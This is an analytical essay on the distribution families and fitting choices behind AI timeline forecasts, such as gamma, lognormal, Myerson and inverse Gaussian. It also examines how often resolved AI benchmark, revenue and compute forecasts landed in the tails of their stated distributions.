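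In the survey data, when a gamma curve could not match all three answers, minimising the squared error tended to fit two of them well and miss the third. In the worst cases, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. Switching to the log loss removed the worst errors.

He then replaced the gamma with "flexible" distributions, proprietary curves that pass through all three answers. The combined forecast hardly changed with these or with the other families he tried, including the Weibull and the generalised gamma.

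He suggests that the effect is small because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand it. Another likely reason is that the respondents disagreed widely. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, 15% of respondents said 35 years or less and another 15% said 500 years or more. Some gave answers so large that the mean was about a million years.

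The averaged gamma curves for that milestone have a 20th percentile of 2051, a median of 2110 and an 80th percentile of 2843. Every individual curve has an exponential tail, but the average has a long tail because it combines forecasts from people who expect automation within decades with forecasts from people who expect it to take many centuries. This is true whichever distribution family is used.

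Other choices did change the result. The survey team's median was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. His version has a 20th percentile of 2048, a median of 2073 and an 80th percentile of 2103. Using the median made a large difference, but he had very low confidence in that choice. The flexible curves, in which he had high confidence, made almost no difference.

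The distribution family still matters if someone uses an individual response. For the respondent with a median of 20 years and a 90th percentile of 50, the chance of a wait longer than 200 years is 0.0007% with a gamma curve, 0.06% with a lognormal and 0.4% with a log-logistic.

### Can a three-parameter family match any three answers?

Adamczewski remarks that he knows of no three-parameter family that can match any three points, which is why he used his own curves. The Myerson distribution can, with some exceptions. For the answers 5, 20 and 50 years, its formula becomes

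t = −10 + 30 × 2^κ,

which gives exactly 5, 20 and 50 at the three percentiles, where κ is −1, 0 and 1.

It also works for respondents who answered about fixed years, though their three probabilities are rarely spaced evenly around 50%. The Myerson curve is a lognormal shifted sideways, and mirrored if the lower gap is the longer one. Changing its shape parameter moves the ratio of the two gaps smoothly from zero to infinity, so some value fits any three increasing points. The median answers in this half of the survey were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, which give

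t = 6.2 + 33.8 × exp(1.71z),

where z is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

The exceptions are answers of 0% or 100%, which many respondents gave, and repeated probabilities. No Myerson curve can pass through these.

A curve that passes through the points can also describe a waiting time poorly. The first formula has a floor at −10 years and puts 2% of its probability on dates before the survey. The second rules out the first six years. Fitting the first set of answers on a logarithmic scale moves the floor to zero but introduces a ceiling at about 300 years. The Johnson-based curve with a floor at zero avoids both problems for percentiles spaced evenly around the median. Adamczewski's remark is therefore mathematically wrong, but his reason for wanting a better curve still holds.

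### Lognormals in AI 2027

The forecasting models behind AI 2027 relied mainly on lognormals. For most inputs, Lifland and Jurkovic stated an 80% interval and fitted a lognormal to it, which makes the median the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. Epoch AI used the same method in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, where one input is a lognormal with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from an internal poll.

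Fitting a lognormal to the two ends of an interval is quick, but it can override the forecaster's stated median. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated how long it would take AI to learn to work without external feedback. Their median was 18.3 months, and their 80% interval ran from 1.7 to 58 months. A lognormal fitted to those two ends has a median of 9.9 months. On a log scale, the forecasters' median is twice as far from the lower end as from the upper end, which is too lopsided for even a two-piece normal to match.

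One of the two models extrapolated METR's time horizon. Lifland's interval for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years of human work, with a median of ten years. The horizon started at 15 minutes, and his median doubling time was 4.5 months. He gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table shows the implied waits from early 2025, in months, before the model's adjustments for AI's help with research and for cost and speed.

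| Pace of doubling | 1 month of work | 10 years of work | 1,200 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 10% faster | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Constant | 42 | 73 | 104 |
| Each 10% slower | 65 | 168 | 366 |

If the doublings get faster, AI reaches even an infinite time horizon in only 45 months, so the distribution of the required horizon hardly matters beyond its median. If the doubling time is constant, each tenfold increase in the required horizon adds 15 months, so a heavy tail in hours of work becomes a much thinner tail in calendar time. At Lifland's median requirement, the wait ranges from about three years to fourteen, depending on which of the three growth patterns is used.

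### The inverse-Gaussian objection

Peter Johnson objected to using lognormals for doubling times. He preferred the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a randomly fluctuating process with a steady upward drift takes to reach a given level. He argued that a lognormal with the same mean and variance gives far too much probability to extremely short doubling times.

Lifland replied that the two curves looked very similar when plotted. Johnson later narrowed the objection to one input in the second model, the doubling time after AI had mastered the RE-Bench tasks. Its 80% interval ran from 0.5 to 18 months. The matching inverse Gaussian has a mean of 7.97 months and a shape parameter of 1.315.

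| | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doubling in under 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Chance of doubling in under 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| Chance of doubling in under 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 90th percentile | 18 months | 18.7 months |

Johnson was right about the extreme, where the lognormal gives over 20 times as much probability as the inverse Gaussian. But the inverse Gaussian gives more probability to doubling times under a month and has a shorter median, so using it would have made the forecast earlier overall.

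Johnson's better argument was that the interval is so wide that the uncertainty itself drives the fast forecasts, because the mean doubling time is much longer than the median. The forecasters' median assumptions imply about five doublings between mastering RE-Bench and the next milestone, which would take 2.5 months in total at the 10th-percentile doubling time. If we keep the mean but use the narrower relative spread of the model's earlier doubling-time input, the 10th-percentile doubling time rises to 3.7 months and the five doublings take 18 months. With that narrower spread, a lognormal and an inverse Gaussian give nearly the same answer. Johnson added that a narrower range would make him trust the model, and its early dates, more.

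In a May 2025 update, Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. None of the listed changes replaced a lognormal with another family. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and 8 months in the second model. Together, the changes delayed the medians by 18 and 15 months, respectively. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that had made the second model's median about nine months too early.

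### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both models at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027.

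The new model could still depend heavily on a single input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one of them, how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters.

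In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced this dependence by adding two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the overall forecast is a mixture of them.

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which an automated coder arrives and d the doubling time of u − 1, the wait is

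T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. They put the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. This result is sensitive to today's uplift. An internal survey at Anthropic suggested an uplift of 4, which shortens the wait to 13 months. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR considered these figures too low. Using them lengthens the wait to between 33 and 45 months.

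The formula depends on u − 1, so a lognormal for u − 1 is a natural choice, and it makes the wait symmetric. A normal distribution for u with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would put 2% of its probability below 1, where the formula has no answer.

Much of the skew in the overall forecasts' calendar dates disappears when we measure the wait from August 2026 on a log scale. The last column compares the gap from the median to the 90th percentile with the gap from the 10th percentile to the median.

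| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Upper gap ÷ lower gap, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5 months | 15 months | 44 months | 1.0 |
| Halstead | 5 months | 29 months | 281 months | 1.3 |
| Lifland | 10 months | 41 months | 530 months | 1.8 |

A lognormal distribution for the waiting time fits Kokotajlo's percentiles almost perfectly. Fitting Halstead's requires a two-piece normal on the log scale, and Lifland's are at the limit of what that family can match. A lognormal through Lifland's 10th percentile and median would put the 90th in 2040 instead of 2070 and cut the chance of a date after October 2070 from 10% to 1%. Here the choice of distribution would clearly have mattered if he had used a lognormal for the final date.

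The AI Futures Project told a reader that the model produces a long tail because growth in compute and the number of human researchers slows over time, so the same uncertainty about the remaining progress covers more years.

The forecasters also adjust the tails by hand. Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%. That roughly doubles the chance of a date after 2034. For the next stage, from automated coding to an AI better than top experts at nearly everything, he limited the stage's length in each simulation to a maximum of two, five or ten years, or set no maximum. Each simulation also had a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum for this stage. These adjustments are judgements about bottlenecks and hardware that the model leaves out, and he could not have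 got them by choosing a different standard distribution family.

### Scenarios with intervals around them

Epoch AI used scenarios for the largest uncertainties in its projection of how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 by the start of 2027 in its median scenario, 10 in the conservative one and 80 in the aggressive one. The scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models, and how many models come close to the largest.

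Each projection also has an 80% interval, which covers only the three inputs that are the same in every scenario: hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. A reader who treats the median scenario's interval as the total uncertainty will be overconfident. For example, if that interval ran from 20 to 45 models, a factor of 1.5 either side of 30, the projections from both other scenarios would lie far outside it.

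The choice of distribution family has little effect on the inputs inside the interval. Epoch AI used a lognormal distribution for the length of the largest training run. Its 10th percentile stays at 100 days, and its 90th percentile grows by 31% a year at first. The projected counts were not sensitive to this input.

The spread of compute across models mattered more. Epoch AI represented it with a histogram of models from 2010 to 2024 rather than a formula, measuring each model relative to the largest run of its time. The histogram has a heavy tail, with a few models at the frontier and many far below it. Its shape varies from year to year, and switching between the shapes of 2010 and 2017 could change the projected counts by up to a factor of two. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP was at the frontier in 2025 but would be about average by 2030, so the count increasingly depends on the middle of the distribution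 as well as its upper end.

Epoch AI calls its outer scenarios of 10 and 80 models "plausible extremes" but gives them no probabilities, so the tail depends almost entirely on what the reader assumes. If 10 and 80 are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal, the median is 28, close to Epoch AI's 30, and the chance of more than 160 models is 1.6%. A log-logistic with the same percentiles raises that chance to 2.5%. If 10 and 80 are instead the 25th and 75th percentiles, the chance under a lognormal is 13%.

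## How often have outcomes fallen in the tails of AI forecasts?

Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 can soon be checked against the actual count. Many other AI forecasts can already be checked, and in most of the big surprises, progress was faster than expected. What we can learn about tails from those surprises depends partly on how the forecasts are scored, because several common scores barely change when a forecast's tail is wrong.

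### Scoring a whole distribution

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside the stated intervals. Good 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Coverage doesn't measure how far outside the interval a miss lands.

The probability integral transform uses the whole curve. It replaces each outcome y with F(y), the percentile at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are right, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many outcomes. A pile-up near 1 means that outcomes were often higher than the forecasts allowed, and pile-ups at both ends mean that the forecasts were too narrow. Bandy and colleagues condense the result into a reliability score,

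RS = ∫₀¹ (u − C(u))² du,

where C(u) is the share of outcomes at or below percentile u. Extreme outcomes barely affect it. If 1% of outcomes land above the stated 99.9th percentile, ten times too many, the gap between u and C(u) at that point is only 0.009 before squaring.

For a continuous quantity, the log score is log₂ f(y), where f is the forecast's density. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead compares the cumulative distribution with a step at the outcome:

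CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx,

where H is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Lower is better, and for a forecast that names a single value the CRPS is simply the absolute error. A tail-weighted version integrates only over values of x above some threshold.

Suppose two forecasters give log₁₀ compute the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles: 27.36, 28 and 28.64. One uses a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other a logistic curve with a scale of 0.292. With z and w for the outcome's distance above 28, divided by 0.5 and 0.292 respectively, their scores are

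normal CRPS = 0.5 × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

logistic CRPS = 0.292 × [w + 2 ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) − 1].

Each cell of the table gives the normal forecaster's score first and the logistic forecaster's second.

| Outcome (FLOP) | Log score in bits (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | CRPS above 10²⁹ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10²⁸ | −0.44 / −0.39 | 0.148 / 0.146 | 0.00005 / 0.00015 |
| 10²⁹ | −3.21 / −3.26 | 0.726 / 0.727 | 0.00005 / 0.00015 |
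| 10³⁰ | −11.87 / −8.12 | 1.718 / 1.709 | 0.992 / 0.982 |

The normal curve gives a 0.003% chance of exceeding 10³⁰ FLOP and the logistic curve gives 0.1%. If the outcome is 10³⁰ FLOP, the logistic forecaster's log score is 3.7 bits better. The CRPS differs by half a per cent, and weighting the tail raises that difference to only 1%. Both forecasters have the same coverage because their 80% intervals are identical.

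If the logistic curve is exactly right, a forecaster who uses a normal curve does worse on average by 0.025 bits per forecast on the log score, by less than 0.1% on the CRPS, and by about 0.3% on the tail-weighted CRPS. The log score is therefore the only one of the three that strongly rewards an accurate tail. But it requires a full density, and most AI surveys collect only two or three percentiles, so the published record consists mainly of medians and coverage.

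Judging forecasters only on the outcomes that turned out to be extreme favours anyone who always predicts extremes, because their false alarms are not counted. The tail-weighted CRPS avoids this problem by scoring ordinary outcomes too, which is why its first two rows are not zero.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to make a model misclassify them.

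*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both in the far upper tail of the forecast. Video recognition also improved faster than expected, but recognition of altered images improved more slowly, and these two results were less extreme though still somewhat in the tails.

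Hypermind's interface was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a curve could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider curve would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a MATH forecast with no limit on its shape, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

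The record MATH result was published on the day the question resolved and raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. When one publication can raise a score by 43 points, a distribution with a single peak describes the possible outcomes poorly, however heavy its tails.

Steinhardt then registered forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

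### Superforecasters and experts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and 89 were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four on AI benchmarks and contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the progress that occurred.

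| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These surprises are mostly milder than Hypermind's. The superforecasters had done worse in the tournament's first round, when their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. The score passed 55% a year early. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to their failure to predict the jump to 50.3% around the time of the first round. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

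The same people made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Giving every technology forecast a longer tail toward fast progress would therefore have improved their AI forecasts but worsened their carbon-capture forecasts.

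Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and rare events that did not happen, which many of the questions concerned. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

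### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the organisation AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Most found the survey through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents gave a median and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these forecasts with the outcomes.

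| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
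| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Of the 906 intervals, 77% contained the result, close to the intended 80%. Five results were above the median forecast and two were below. If results were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, at least five of seven would be above it 23% of the time, so the medians show no clear bias.

The revenue forecast was the furthest off, and about half of the error came from the baseline. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, but part of that figure was four months old. Actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times higher. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the stated baseline, but it grew 4.75-fold from the correct one, which is 1.4 times the expected growth.

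Some forecasters also overlooked ceilings. The survey gave a maximum score for each RE-Bench task, which implies that the highest achievable score was about 1.82, but a few people forecast more. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, above the 84% ceiling implied by OpenAI's later audit. Epoch AI thinks too few problems were flawed to explain the shortfall, but the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the problems.

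Forecasters who expected the fastest progress sometimes overestimated it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the organization's staff, who ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each did worst on a coding or research benchmark where they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The survey closed on 25 January 2026 and its questions are about the end of the year, so it has no results yet. The 2025 group forecast was the median of the individual medians. A forecast of that kind is a single number for each question, so even after the questions resolve, it is impossible to check whether outcomes fell in its tails.

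### FrontierMath at 94%

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with 50% for the median member of the public. Of the experts, 23% gave a median of 90% or more.

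Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

The test had changed in the meantime. All scores rose when the corrected version came out in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

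If all the fatal errors flagged in May were real, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67%, and a model that solves 94% of the sound problems would have scored about 63% on it. In log-odds, the distance from 32% to 63% is 1.3 and from 63% to 94% is 2.2, so the repair may account for more than half of the miss. The forecast was still too low. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 52% of one part of the main problem set and 42% of the other, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which makes about 50% overall.

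Todd's forecast for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was also too low. Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd was not unusually pessimistic, since only a quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

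By Todd's own count, three of the five outcomes fell inside the stated intervals and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than forecast. If the intervals were the 25th-to-75th percentile ranges that the panel asks for, they should have contained two or three of the outcomes, so Todd's coverage was fine. The problem was the size of the two misses, which coverage does not measure.

Todd gives two reasons for them. The first is that Todd thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The second is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often ended up about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. A forecaster with two scenarios in mind can easily put the median between them, at a value the forecaster wouldn't expect under either one.

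Forecasters gave probabilities instead of percentiles for famous open problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind.

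### Time horizons

Before the survey closed, an AI model had already come close to the panel's median forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, and had passed one of them. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members predicted the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

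Cotra had a similar experience with the time horizon for 50% success. On 14 January 2026 she gave 15, 24 and 40 hours as her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles for the end of the year. In February, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. A lognormal distribution fitted to her January median and 80th percentile gives only a 0.9% chance of exceeding 100 hours.

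This forecast may never be scored conclusively, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons this long. Even the interval around the February estimate included all three of her percentiles.

### Compute has been less surprising

Resolved forecasts of compute are much rarer. The Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* is one of the few with percentiles to check. For its first date, the crowd's lower quartile, median and upper quartile were 7,700, 17,000 and 37,300 petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The result was 13,500, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is between the quartiles and slightly below the median. The lower and upper quartiles are each a factor of 2.2 from the median, so a lognormal fits all three almost perfectly. That lognormal puts the result at the 42nd percentile.

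The same question resolved at 31,700 for a second date. Because the question is about the largest run *ever*, the second result could not have been lower than the first, so the two are not independent.

The forecast for a date that is still unresolved has quartiles of 7.0 million, 71.9 million and 1.1 billion. The upper quartile is 15 times the median, while the median is about 10 times the lower quartile, so the forecast skews upwards even on a log scale. GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 11 million, has already passed the lower quartile.

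Steinhardt's contest also included two questions on compute, but his review leaves them out. The other evidence comes from trends that give no percentiles. In 2024, Epoch AI measured fourfold annual growth in compute. At that rate, compute would have risen from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷. Cotra's biological-anchors forecast went wrong, but mainly on algorithms. The growth rates in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective imply that after five years the forecast would be too low by a factor of 4 for compute and 65 for algorithms.

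These results are consistent with compute being easier to forecast than capability, perhaps because companies must order chips and power years ahead. But one crowd forecast and two trend lines are too little evidence to establish that, and they contain almost no information about the tails.

### What kind of mistake were the misses?

An outcome in the far tail can mean that the forecast had the wrong centre, too little spread, too little skew or too thin a tail. Each fault produces a different pattern over many forecasts. The table shows how often outcomes would fall beyond the stated percentiles of a normally distributed forecast with just one of these faults.

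| Fault in the forecast | Above the median | Above the 95th percentile | Above the 99th percentile | Below the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Centre too low by one standard deviation | 84% | 26% | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| True spread 1.5 times as wide on both sides | 50% | 14% | 6.0% | 14% |
| True spread 1.5 times as wide above the median only | 50% | 14% | 6.0% | 5% |
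| Tails too thin (truth is Student t, ν = 3, with the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) | 50% | 6.3% | 2.9% | 6.3% |

If a normal forecast's centre is one standard deviation too low, outcomes above its 99th percentile will be nine times as common as they should be, whereas a much heavier-tailed distribution would make them only three times as common. A cluster of extreme outcomes on one side is therefore better evidence that the centre is wrong than that the tails are too thin.

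Forecasts centred on the wrong value best explain the AI record. Several results that were extreme for one group were ordinary for another. The 2023 MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's distribution but at Steinhardt's 66th percentile. FrontierMath's 40.7% at the end of 2025 almost exactly matched the median of the 2025 survey. Todd, forecasting more than six months after that survey opened, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. These forecasters differed in where they centred their distributions and how wide they made them.

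Too little spread also contributed to the tail outcomes, at least in 2022. The MMLU result was 11 points above the forecast, or only 0.47 in log-odds. That should be an unremarkable error for a forecast a year ahead, but the distribution was so narrow that the result fell in its far tail. One of the other three results showed slower progress than forecast, which cannot be explained by centres that were too low on every benchmark. By 2025, coverage of 77% showed little sign of overconfidence outside the revenue question.

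The case that forecasts had too little skew is harder to make. In all of the largest capability misses, progress was faster than forecast, but medians that were too low would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a set of forecasts whose medians were right but whose outcomes still landed above the upper bounds more often than below the lower ones. Central banks have far longer forecasting records and have still struggled to show that their skews contained any information.

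Thin tails alone cannot account for the results of the 2022 contest. Suppose the MATH and MMLU results both exceeded the 99th percentile of a curve with perfectly chosen tails. The chance of exactly two such results in four independent forecasts is 0.06%. A heavier-tailed family with the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would have made the log scores less bad, but those percentiles would still have been wrong.

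There is also a selection effect, because people write retrospectives about surprises, and the benchmarks that get the most attention are often those on which scores have jumped. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, but that result is less memorable than a score of 94% on FrontierMath.

### Why many questions count as few

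The 906 intervals in the 2025 survey estimate coverage only about as precisely as 95 independent intervals would, because everyone who answered a question faced the same result. Coverage varied from 58% to 87% across the seven questions, far more than chance would produce among independent respondents. Treating the questions as the units of observation gives the overall coverage of 77% a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if each interval were an independent trial.

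The questions are related to one another as well. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. If n forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ, they reveal as much about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth 1.9 independent questions, and no number of further questions can raise that above 2.

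In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave each of the four AI results a probability of 20.1% or less. How strongly this counts against their forecasts depends on how correlated the results were. If the results were independent and the forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of all four occurring would be at most 0.201⁴, or 0.16%, which is strong evidence against the forecasts. If one common factor drove all four, the chance could be as high as 20%, which is little evidence against them. The actual correlation is somewhere in between, and probably closer to the common-factor case for MATH and MMLU, since better language models raised both scores.

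Different studies also overlap. Hypermind, Metaculus, Steinhardt and the tournament all forecast scores on MATH and MMLU, and the 2025 survey and the expert panel both covered FrontierMath. Much of the record covers just two episodes, the rapid progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 and the advance in mathematics and coding since late 2024.

Pooling forecasts from experts who disagree is a partial remedy. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's answers and 51% from differences between experts. If variation here means variance, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical individual's. Pooling therefore widens a forecast without requiring a heavier-tailed family of distributions, but it can't help with a surprise that nobody on the panel expected.

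### What an empty tail would prove

Suppose one distribution family gives each outcome a 1% chance of exceeding some threshold, another gives 0.3%, and a forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts. The chance that no outcome exceeds the threshold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, under the first family and 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%, under the second. Observing no such outcomes therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the second, thinner-tailed family. If the 100 forecasts are so closely related that they amount to ten independent ones, the two chances are 90% and 97%, and observing no such outcomes provides almost no evidence about which family is right.

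It would take about 425 independent forecasts with no exceedances to reach 20-to-1 odds in favor of the thinner-tailed family. The Hypermind contest, the tournament, the 2025 survey and Todd's panel forecasts together have just over twenty numerical or dated AI results.

Most of those studies also did not ask about the far tail. An expert who gives a 25th and a 75th percentile leaves a quarter of the probability above the range, and nobody can tell whether 94% on FrontierMath was that expert's 80th percentile or their 99.9th. Surveys with an open-ended top category have the same problem. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the top category for inflation began at about 5% in 2021–23, when the average forecast peaked at 5.1% and actual inflation at 10.6%. Vansteenberghe, in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, points out that analysts must assume where the probability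 lies within such a category, because forecasters do not report it. The survey can therefore show how much probability forecasters gave to inflation above 5%, but not whether they had 6% or 10% in mind.
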